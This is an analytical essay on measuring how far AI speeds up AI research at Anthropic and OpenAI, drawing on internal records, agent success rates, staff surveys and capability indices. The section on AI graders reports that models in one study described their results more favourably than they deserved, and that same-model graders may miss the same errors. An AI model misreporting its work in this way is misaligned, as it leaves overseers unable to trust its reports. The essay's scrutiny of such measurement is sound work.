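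All four infrastructure cases were successes, and a reader cannot tell how many other attempts failed. This hardly affects the 0.7% figure, because Google measured it across its data centres after deployment, but it makes the gain from the next attempt much harder to predict.

Few of the reports compare their results with what people would have achieved in the same time without AI. OpenAI's comparison for the AMD work implies that engineers would have needed about a year to make similar progress, so the models brought that progress forward by about seven months.

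Published cases can also make AI's contribution look too small. Companies announce a 23% faster kernel or a famous proof, but not the small fixes that agents make every day. A thousand improvements of 0.1% each would compound to make training 2.7 times as efficient.

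## Records of AI use inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies' internal systems log code changes, experiments and agent sessions, so they record even small fixes that no company would announce. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish totals from these records. The totals cover far more work than any trial or case study, and some include failures. But neither company had a comparison group that worked without AI, and each chose what to count.

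### Inputs, activity and outputs

Suppose agents in the text-filter project ran for 40 hours at a cost of $500, which are inputs. The team produced 3,000 lines of code and ran 12 experiments, which are activity. The filter let the company train an equally good model with 2% less computing power, and that saving is the output. If the filter had been useless, the inputs and activity would have been the same.

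Only outputs show directly whether AI research is going faster, but they take months to appear, and it is hard to tell how much of them AI caused. Most published figures measure inputs and activity, which are easier to count. The companies' own labels can be confusing. For example, OpenAI's November report lists lines of code and experiments as outputs, alongside the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers do produce code and experiments, but a company can double both without improving its models.

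### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to estimate the share of its AI research and development that AI performs. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks and sorted them into categories. Claude then researched the work, and a separate Claude rated how large a part AI played. The index gives more weight to work that takes more human time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

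By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises, which is close to AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level Anthropic calls collaboration, but none of it was fully autonomous.

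The rise from under 1% to 26% probably looks more abrupt than the change in daily work, because a task counts towards the figure only once Claude does most of it. If "most" means more than half, a kind of work enters the figure all at once when Claude's part grows from 45% to 55%. Progress on tasks where Claude's part is still below the threshold does not change the figure.

The index also doesn't measure speed, because it could be 26% whether the labour uplift was large or small. Suppose the weights reflect how long the work took before AI. If Claude's 26% now required no human time and nothing else got faster, Amdahl's law would give a labour uplift of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. The true uplift could be much higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, if supervising Claude takes up much of the time it saves.

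The index also makes the human part of the work look smaller than it is, for two reasons. Weighting by time counts a ten-minute decision about which experiment to scale up as a forty-eighth of a day of coding, although the decision may matter more to the next model. And Claude can only research work that leaves a record, so the index may miss some of what people decide in conversation.

### The share of code and the amount of code

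As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other software generated automatically.

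Even an exact figure for AI's share of code would be a poor measure of productivity. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. AI's share is 90% if the engineer now writes 10 lines and Claude writes 90, which leaves the total unchanged, but also if the engineer still writes 100 and Claude adds 900, which raises the total tenfold. In 2025, Redwood Research published a guess that engineers at a company with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive, since AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort.

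The amount of merged code per person is more informative. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The figure is an average over everyone who contributed merged code in the previous twelve months, so a minority of very heavy users of agents could account for much of the increase.

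If Claude wrote 80% of the code and total output was eight times the old amount, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what engineers used to produce in total. Yet Anthropic says its engineers now mostly direct and review, and one employee had gone about five months without writing any code. A good deal of the code not attributed to Claude must therefore be code that nobody typed, so the 20% doesn't measure how much people still write.

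Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The size of the overstatement depends on how valuable the extra code is.

### What eight times the code implies about research

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out the labour uplift that would explain the eightfold increase. (Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.) Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and assumes that each used to take half the time. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the model,

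research output = √(code × other work)

If code grows eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output grows by √8, or about 2.8 times.

This seems to depend on how well coding can replace other work, which nobody has measured. Kwa's most interesting finding is that it hardly matters, provided that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will shift their time towards thinking. The total amount of code can then rise eightfold only if AI has made coding extremely fast. If code is a good replacement for other work, researchers will spend most of their day on it, and a smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code. Kwa's equations give these results for an eightfold increase:

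| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

In this model, σ cannot be 0. If it were, even instant coding could at most double research output, and researchers would have no use for more than twice the code. Kwa considers a coding speed-up of more than 23-fold implausible and concludes that σ is above 0.5. Anthropic could test this by recording how much time its researchers now spend on code.

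The assumption that coding used to take half the time has a much larger effect on the uplift. In the Cobb-Douglas version, the uplift is 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%. Kwa chose half because most people consulted found it reasonable, but is substantially uncertain about it.

The model also counts a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from 2024, though AI systems tend to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who worked on tasks both with and without access to AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they had access. Adjusting for Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4 times and the uplift to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models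 don't write much longer code.

People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. The model allows for some of this, since each additional line is worth less than the last, but people may write more of it than is sensible because it is easy or enjoyable. A colleague of Kwa's objected that the argument fails if AI code is 1.5 times as long as handwritten code and half of it has very little value. Useful code would then have grown by a factor of about 2.7 and research output by 1.6.

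AI may also speed up some code much more than other code. If it makes throwaway scripts 27 times as fast to write, but only triples the speed of writing code that a large training run depends on, most of the new lines will be scripts and the line count will exaggerate the gain. Adjusting for both this and the longer code brings Kwa's estimate to about 2. But the model excludes any help AI gives with work other than coding. Kwa's overall guess is an uplift of around 2.5, and probably more than 2.

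That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it depends heavily on an assumption about time use that Anthropic could replace with data. It also shows that a large increase in activity can produce a much smaller increase in AI progress. An uplift of 2.8 with a labour exponent of 0.55 makes software research about 1.8 times as fast. If hardware supplied half of earlier progress and continues to improve at its old pace, overall progress is 1.4 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its overall rate of progress.

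### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI published its figures in two reports, in September and November 2026. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The November figures come from The Rundown AI and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
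|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime for each human workday | 3.1 workdays | 5.7 workdays |
| Value of agent use per day, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Value of agent use per day, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

Until June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure into 24.8 hours of agent runtime for every eight hours of human work. The runtime includes that of subagents, which other agents start. If one agent starts three more and all four search the same files for two hours, the total rises by eight hours, whether or not they find anything. In October, more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

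Between August and October, the dollar value of the median researcher's agent use roughly quadrupled, while average runtime less than doubled. Comparing a median with an average is rough, but it suggests that much of the growth in spending came from a higher cost per hour of runtime. OpenAI says that a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the agents work can contribute. The dollar figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, and running its own models presumably costs the company less.

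AI use at OpenAI has grown quickly in other departments as well as in research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* measures use by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. By June 2026, the median member of the research staff generated 56 times as many tokens with AI as in November 2025. Customer support reached 32 times its earlier level and the legal department 13 times. The legal department's figure does not mean that OpenAI's lawyers do 13 times as much legal work, and the research figure is no better as an estimate of growth in research.

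An input such as compute can also move from one use to another without changing the total. In early August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its new and strongest model, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers found other uses for about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total number of chips in use barely changed.

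### Experiments, planning and requests for help

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also rose during 2026, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that growth in computing power could explain the rise. A company that doubles its experiment compute can run twice as many experiments of the same size, even if agents contribute nothing. But somebody still has to set up and interpret those experiments, so agents may be helping researchers use the extra compute. The count cannot separate these two causes, and it treats a five-minute test the same as a week-long run.

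To find out what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the text that agents produced into the six phases of Epoch AI's task list. Every kind of work grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring training runs also grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small share.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that people still do the choosing, because planning would make up a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. A decision to abandon an approach can fit into one sentence, while a training script can run to a thousand lines. OpenAI's interviews for the November report are more useful because they concern the ideas themselves, though they depend on memory and on how people share out credit. According to The Rundown AI, staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind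 GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's agent, had helped to generate key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. They also still complained about the agents' research judgement.

One of OpenAI's records avoids many of these problems because it reflects what people did when they needed help and doesn't rely on an AI system to grade anything. Posts in an internal channel where researchers asked other teams for technical support fell during 2026, and OpenAI knows of no other channel with human helpers that took over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. This is good evidence that agents have replaced some of the help colleagues used to give, but it doesn't show how much time this saved.

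### How often agents succeed

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks from its staff reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly completed the user's tasks without needing correction.

OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a person. Between March and October 2026, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures come from the November report, which used a new method, so they are not directly comparable with those in the September report. The earlier figures also counted tasks in which a person stepped in. In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours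 had involved at least one intervention.

By the break-even rule for checking, delegating a three-hour task at a 23% success rate saves time on average only if prompting and checking take less than about 41 minutes. At 46%, the limit is about 83 minutes. Doubling the success rate therefore makes many more tasks worth delegating, even though agents still need help with more than half of them.

The averages combine very different kinds of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the second result as a 75% failure rate. That may overstate the failures, because agents could have completed some of the remaining tasks with a person's help.

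Because of these differences, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If 10% of tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, the rates above give an overall success rate of 30%. If researchers learn to delegate more monitoring and it grows to 40% of tasks, the overall rate rises to 47%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its results, and its September report shows growth in monitoring. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this problem, because both kinds of work can take three hours.

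Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, because people who trust agents more give them harder problems, on which the agents fail more often. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues looked at individual Codex users outside OpenAI. The share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. To separate better agents from better delegation, a company could give each new model the same set of old tasks from its own records. Until a company publishes such a test, the doubling from 23% to 46% is good evidence that researchers get more from their agents, but weaker evidence about whether the cause is better agents or better delegation.

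### AI systems as graders

In most of these measurements, an AI system also evaluates the work. Claude rates how much Claude contributes to Anthropic's research and judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI uses an agent to classify its researchers' sessions. A company with thousands of sessions to grade has hardly any alternative, but the grader may miss the same errors as the model it grades. If an agent overlooks a subtle bug, another copy of the same model may well overlook it too.

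A constant bias would distort the level of a success rate more than its trend. The bias could also grow, which would be more serious. The models in InnovationEval described their results much more favourably than they deserved, and a newer model might write more convincing summaries without doing better work. People could check for this by grading a random sample of each month's sessions themselves.

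OpenAI's September figures also leave out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If 40 sessions out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 60%. Unclear outcomes are probably more common in open-ended research than in routine coding, which would make the success rates less reliable for the work most relevant to AGI.

Results can also be counted before their mistakes are found. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can settle whether a sign is wrong, but a flawed conclusion from a noisy training experiment may stay in use for much longer.

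### Commercial interest and comparisons between companies

Both companies sell the agents whose usefulness they report. Anthropic published its index about two months before a planned stock-market debut that could be the largest ever, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). These interests are a reason for caution about which figures the companies chose to publish, more than for suspicion that they made them up. Both also published results that do little for sales, such as OpenAI's 25% for serving code and its staff's complaints about "AI slop". The companies also have a reason to withhold their most informative records, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence, because they fear helping competitors.

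The published figures can't be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic's 26% is the share of all its research and development work that AI leads, weighted by human time. OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over. A company could reach 46% while delegating very little, or have AI lead a quarter of its work while many of the AI's attempts fail.

Google DeepMind's reports on AlphaEvolve measure improvements to particular systems, such as the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time. These are real outputs, which makes them more solid evidence than counts of code or agent hours, but they do not show how the company's researchers divide their ordinary work with AI. Toner and colleagues describe the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Because each company defines its own measures,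 differences between companies may reflect their definitions as much as their research.

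## What researchers say about their own speed-up

Company records show how much work agents do, but not how long people would have needed to do it without them. The simplest way to estimate that is to ask the people who use the agents. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 1.5 times as productive as they would be without AI, and in autumn 2026 the staff estimate was about 12 times. However, the questions and respondents differed between these surveys, and METR's first trial had already found that experienced developers can believe AI is saving them time while it slows them down.

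### The answers since August 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and were 50% more productive because of it. For a year earlier, they estimated 28% and 20%. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity. But more than half thought they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Staff reported the smallest gains in design and planning.

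In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. They estimated how much they produced with the model compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer, first reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, was about four times as much. Anthropic later said the true uplift was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about what the question meant, but it still found the overall claim plausible.

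Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also used three questions to measure how many times more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2. One was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and another was how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

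*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 59% of Anthropic's staff said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The question was about tasks that suit AI, so the answers describe task speed-up and not labour uplift. The figure of 12 comes from Cotra, who mentions informal self-reports by Anthropic staff about the company's internal models. It is the weakest number in the series because Cotra gives no sample size or question wording.

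| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | Productivity with Claude | 1.5x |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed with AI | 3x |
| February–April 2026 | The same 349 | Value of their work with AI | 1.4–2x |
| March 2026 | 130 members of Anthropic's research teams | Output with Mythos Preview, on projects they would have worked on anyway | about 4x |
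| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff, number unknown | Uplift from internal models | about 12x |

### Speed and value

METR asked about speed and value separately because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have spent three weeks building that website by hand. If it is as useful as six hours of ordinary work, the week produced as much value as 42 ordinary hours, only 5% more than a 40-hour week without AI.

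One METR researcher started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. METR calls a task like this a "Cadillac task", meaning that people do it only because AI has made it easy. Work that would once have taken months now took minutes, but METR considers the gain in value modest. The researcher had done almost no personal programming before, which suggests that the apps were never worth much.

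More ordinary work also produces a gap. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take an hour each, and half on code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts a code change to one hour and does nothing for documents. The engineer used to finish 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day, and now finishes 4 of each. If the value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes), the same change gives three different uplifts:

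| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old mix of tasks | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 |
| Time saved on the new mix of tasks | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3.0 |

Value always falls between the two time savings if people divide their time well and know where AI helps them. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the new mix, which gives the highest number. To prevent this, the March poll specified projects that people would have worked on anyway. But answers could still include extra tasks within a project, such as building a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand. These tasks are common. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work, which comes to about 16% of all their work.

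### Why the answers tend to be too high

However well a survey question is worded, people have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's first trial got this wrong by about 40 percentage points, and the guess probably becomes harder as people forget what working without AI was like. METR (2026) instead had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which seven of METR's technical staff had generated in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The model's estimates are also guesses, and they cover only tasks for which somebody had chosen to use Claude Code.

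People may also forget the attempts that failed. Suppose an engineer has five tasks that would each take four hours by hand. With AI, four of them take an hour each. On the fifth, the engineer spends three hours with the agent before giving up and doing it by hand. All five take 11 hours instead of 20, a speed-up of 1.8, but an engineer who remembers only the successes will report a speed-up of 4. In the 2025 survey, some of Anthropic's staff did describe losing time, mostly because they had to debug and clean up Claude's code. People are likely to make a similar error just after a new model arrives, when they are thinking of the work it has sped up and have not yet noticed what now takes up most of their day.

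AI enthusiasts are more likely to answer surveys about AI use. Anthropic got 68 of its 132 responses in 2025 by posting in internal channels. It got the other 64 by writing directly to 207 people, and it interviewed the first 53 who replied. METR's response rate was even lower, at about 2% among the people it emailed. In its survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains, so a sample with too many heavy users would inflate the median.

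Loyalty to an employer may also affect the answers. Anthropic's 2025 survey was not anonymous, and the company acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated how much its product helps them. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in METR's survey. METR tentatively suggests that they know about its earlier trial and correct for overconfidence, but they may also correct too much or do work that AI helps with less. Both groups' answers matched what their employer had published, which is a reason not to fully trust either.

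METR looked more closely at the seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the questions about value. Two had public results from the work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two other accounts did not match its sense of what agents can do, and two gave too little detail to judge. The seventh person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. These seven people work outside Anthropic, so their cases cannot show how much its internal models help its researchers, but they are a reason for caution about a claim of 12x.

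### The survey in Anthropic's February risk report

Staff surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its main evidence that the model could not automate this work was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

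METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with this survey. The lowest probability option was "<50%", so if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the results would have looked unanimously reassuring. The introduction also told respondents that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a high-risk capability level in or out, and the table with the key question was about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

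Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic sent direct messages to only those five, and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, although it had only summaries of them. But following up on only the more worrying answers can only reduce their number, even if every conversation is fair.

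METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. This included METR's own tests and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "<1%".

### Greenblatt's consistency test

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research checked the self-reported fourfold figure from the March poll by working out what it would imply for overall AI progress. He interpreted the figure as labour uplift and converted it into overall progress with the Cobb-Douglas formula, assuming that labour has an exponent of 0.55 and that software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress. The table applies this formula to several estimates.

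| Labour uplift | Source of the estimate | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's own guess, April 2026 | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 | Anthropic's March poll | 1.8 times as fast |
| 5.3 | Needed to double progress | 2 times as fast |
| 12 | Informal reports, autumn 2026 | 2.9 times as fast |

A true fourfold uplift should therefore have visibly sped up progress and come close to doubling its pace, but Anthropic said the speed-up was well short of that. Greenblatt thought a fourfold uplift very unlikely. He wrote that if he came to believe in it, his median forecast for an AI system that automates coding would drop from 4 years away to about 1.3. He suspected that well-informed employees would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4, and that the poll had mostly captured "vibes".

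Anthropic's code output provides another check on the poll. In the first quarter of 2026, staff merged 5.8 times as much code per person as before AI. In the simplest model from Kwa (2026), a fourfold uplift would also require the rest of their work, including thinking and meetings, to go 2.8 times as fast. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's illustrative figure, the uplift would be 2.7, or less after adjusting for AI's longer code. The March answer was therefore probably too high, but Greenblatt's 1.55 may have been too low.

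In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

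These findings undermine Greenblatt's forecast more than his method, and they do not show that the March poll was right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If AI supplies 80% of the extra speed now, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula converts that into a labour uplift of about 4 in autumn, when staff were already reporting 12.

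Cotra estimates about 10 from the same acceleration, which is much closer to the staff's 12. The test is inconclusive so far because METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. If AI caused all of the acceleration, Greenblatt's formula gives an uplift of between 1.3 and 12.

### Asking the same question again

Self-reports are more useful for tracking changes than for measuring levels, as long as the question stays the same. METR asked its respondents one question about value for three dates. The median answers were 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x is close to the speed-up that developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed they had at the time. If people overstate the multiplier by the same factor each year, the growth of about half from 1.3x to 2x is still right,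 even though both levels are too high.

Even this growth is uncertain, because respondents gave all three answers at once and had to remember 2025. The exaggeration could also grow over time, since better agents make more Cadillac tasks possible.

Anthropic's figures of 1.5, 4 and 12 do not form a trend of this kind. In METR's survey, changing the question moved the median from 1.4 to 3 among the same people, so different wording could explain much of the rise from 1.5 to 4, though it is less likely to explain a rise to 12. Anthropic's staff almost certainly feel that AI helps them far more than it did in 2025, and they are among the few people who can say anything about the company's unreleased models.

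METR and Greenblatt both want AI companies to run better surveys, but disagree about whom to ask. METR recommends asking managers and productivity researchers, who may be less biased than people judging their own work. Greenblatt would rather ask employees who have thought about the different meanings of uplift and understand them, even if they are not a representative sample. Asking them would reduce confusion about the question, but could skew the sample further towards enthusiasts.

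METR also suggests giving the answers real consequences. Its median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model had estimated the salaries and because employers get most of the benefit. In a future survey, it would like to take away some respondents' AI tools for a month and ask employers how much compensation they would want for the loss.

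## Capability trends and the share of acceleration due to AI

If AI speeds up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. Benchmark scores can be used to check this without relying on how productive researchers feel. This requires first putting the models of 2024 and 2026 on the same scale, then separating AI's help from everything else that changed in between. METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Public scores can be used to partly check the doubling. The 80% is harder to check, and Karthik Tadepalli argues that the true share is less than half.

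### One scale from many benchmarks

No single benchmark works for long. Models of 2026 get nearly everything right on the tests of 2023, and the models of 2023 would have scored close to zero on the tests of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links old and new tests through models that took both. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts a score of

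score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. A computer fits the values of C, D and α to all the known scores at once. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if a third model shares benchmarks with each of them.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

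The formula also shows why easy benchmarks barely distinguish between the best models. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 155 would score 95% and a model at 165 would score 99%. A few faulty questions could hide this difference of four percentage points. This may be one reason the scores of recent models are less certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, is 2.3 points wide, while the interval for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is 6.4 points wide, which is equivalent to more than five months of progress at the recent pace.

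### Time horizons

To estimate time horizons, METR first measures the length of each task in a set by how long it takes people with the right skills. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. On a curve through those two points, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Because the curve is so flat, a small improvement in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. If the success rate on 12-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60%, or one more success in ten tasks, the horizon would roughly double.

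OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% time horizon of 6.5 hours, about half that of Opus 4.6, but scored slightly higher on the ECI (156.2 against 155.0). Comparisons between two models are therefore unreliable, and trends across many models deserve more weight.

Between 2019 and 2024, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, by early 2026 it was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about elevenfold a year. The essay argues that at least one of three things must be true: models can saturate METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without reaching AGI, the fast pace will soon slow a lot, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s. The first is quite plausible, because in the experiments on open-ended research, agents that do very well on tasks with a clear score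 still produced papers that experts rejected.

### The speed-up of 2024

AI doing research contributed little to the faster rise in ECI scores that came with reasoning models. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning at 6 points a year. Agents cannot explain the change, because in 2024 engineers at Anthropic were still copying snippets of code from chatbots.

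Reasoning may not fully explain the acceleration either. The top score among non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, but by 10 points in the next 11 months, up to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points in either direction, so the true early rate could be quite different.

A trend for the whole industry can also speed up without any company speeding up. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue as an example. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. The ECI frontier has a similar problem, because it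 follows whichever company is ahead. A better way to find out whether AI is speeding up research is to follow one company and look at what changed inside it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR studied Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

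The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try these models itself. METR could place them on a timeline using the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It compares growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

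| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, making nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. An earlier estimate, in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7, and Mowshowitz explains that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. The internal models also make it more likely that the change is lasting, whereas the public models alone could still fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace.

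According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. The shape matters because the same answers can fit more than one scale. For example, if three models released a year apart score 130, 140 and 160, progress appears to have doubled from 10 points a year to 20. But if the easier tests cover a wider range of difficulty than the index assumes, the oldest model might belong at 125, and progress would have gone from 15 points a year to 20, which is only 1.3 times as fast. METR got the range from 1.1 to 2.9 by varying its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

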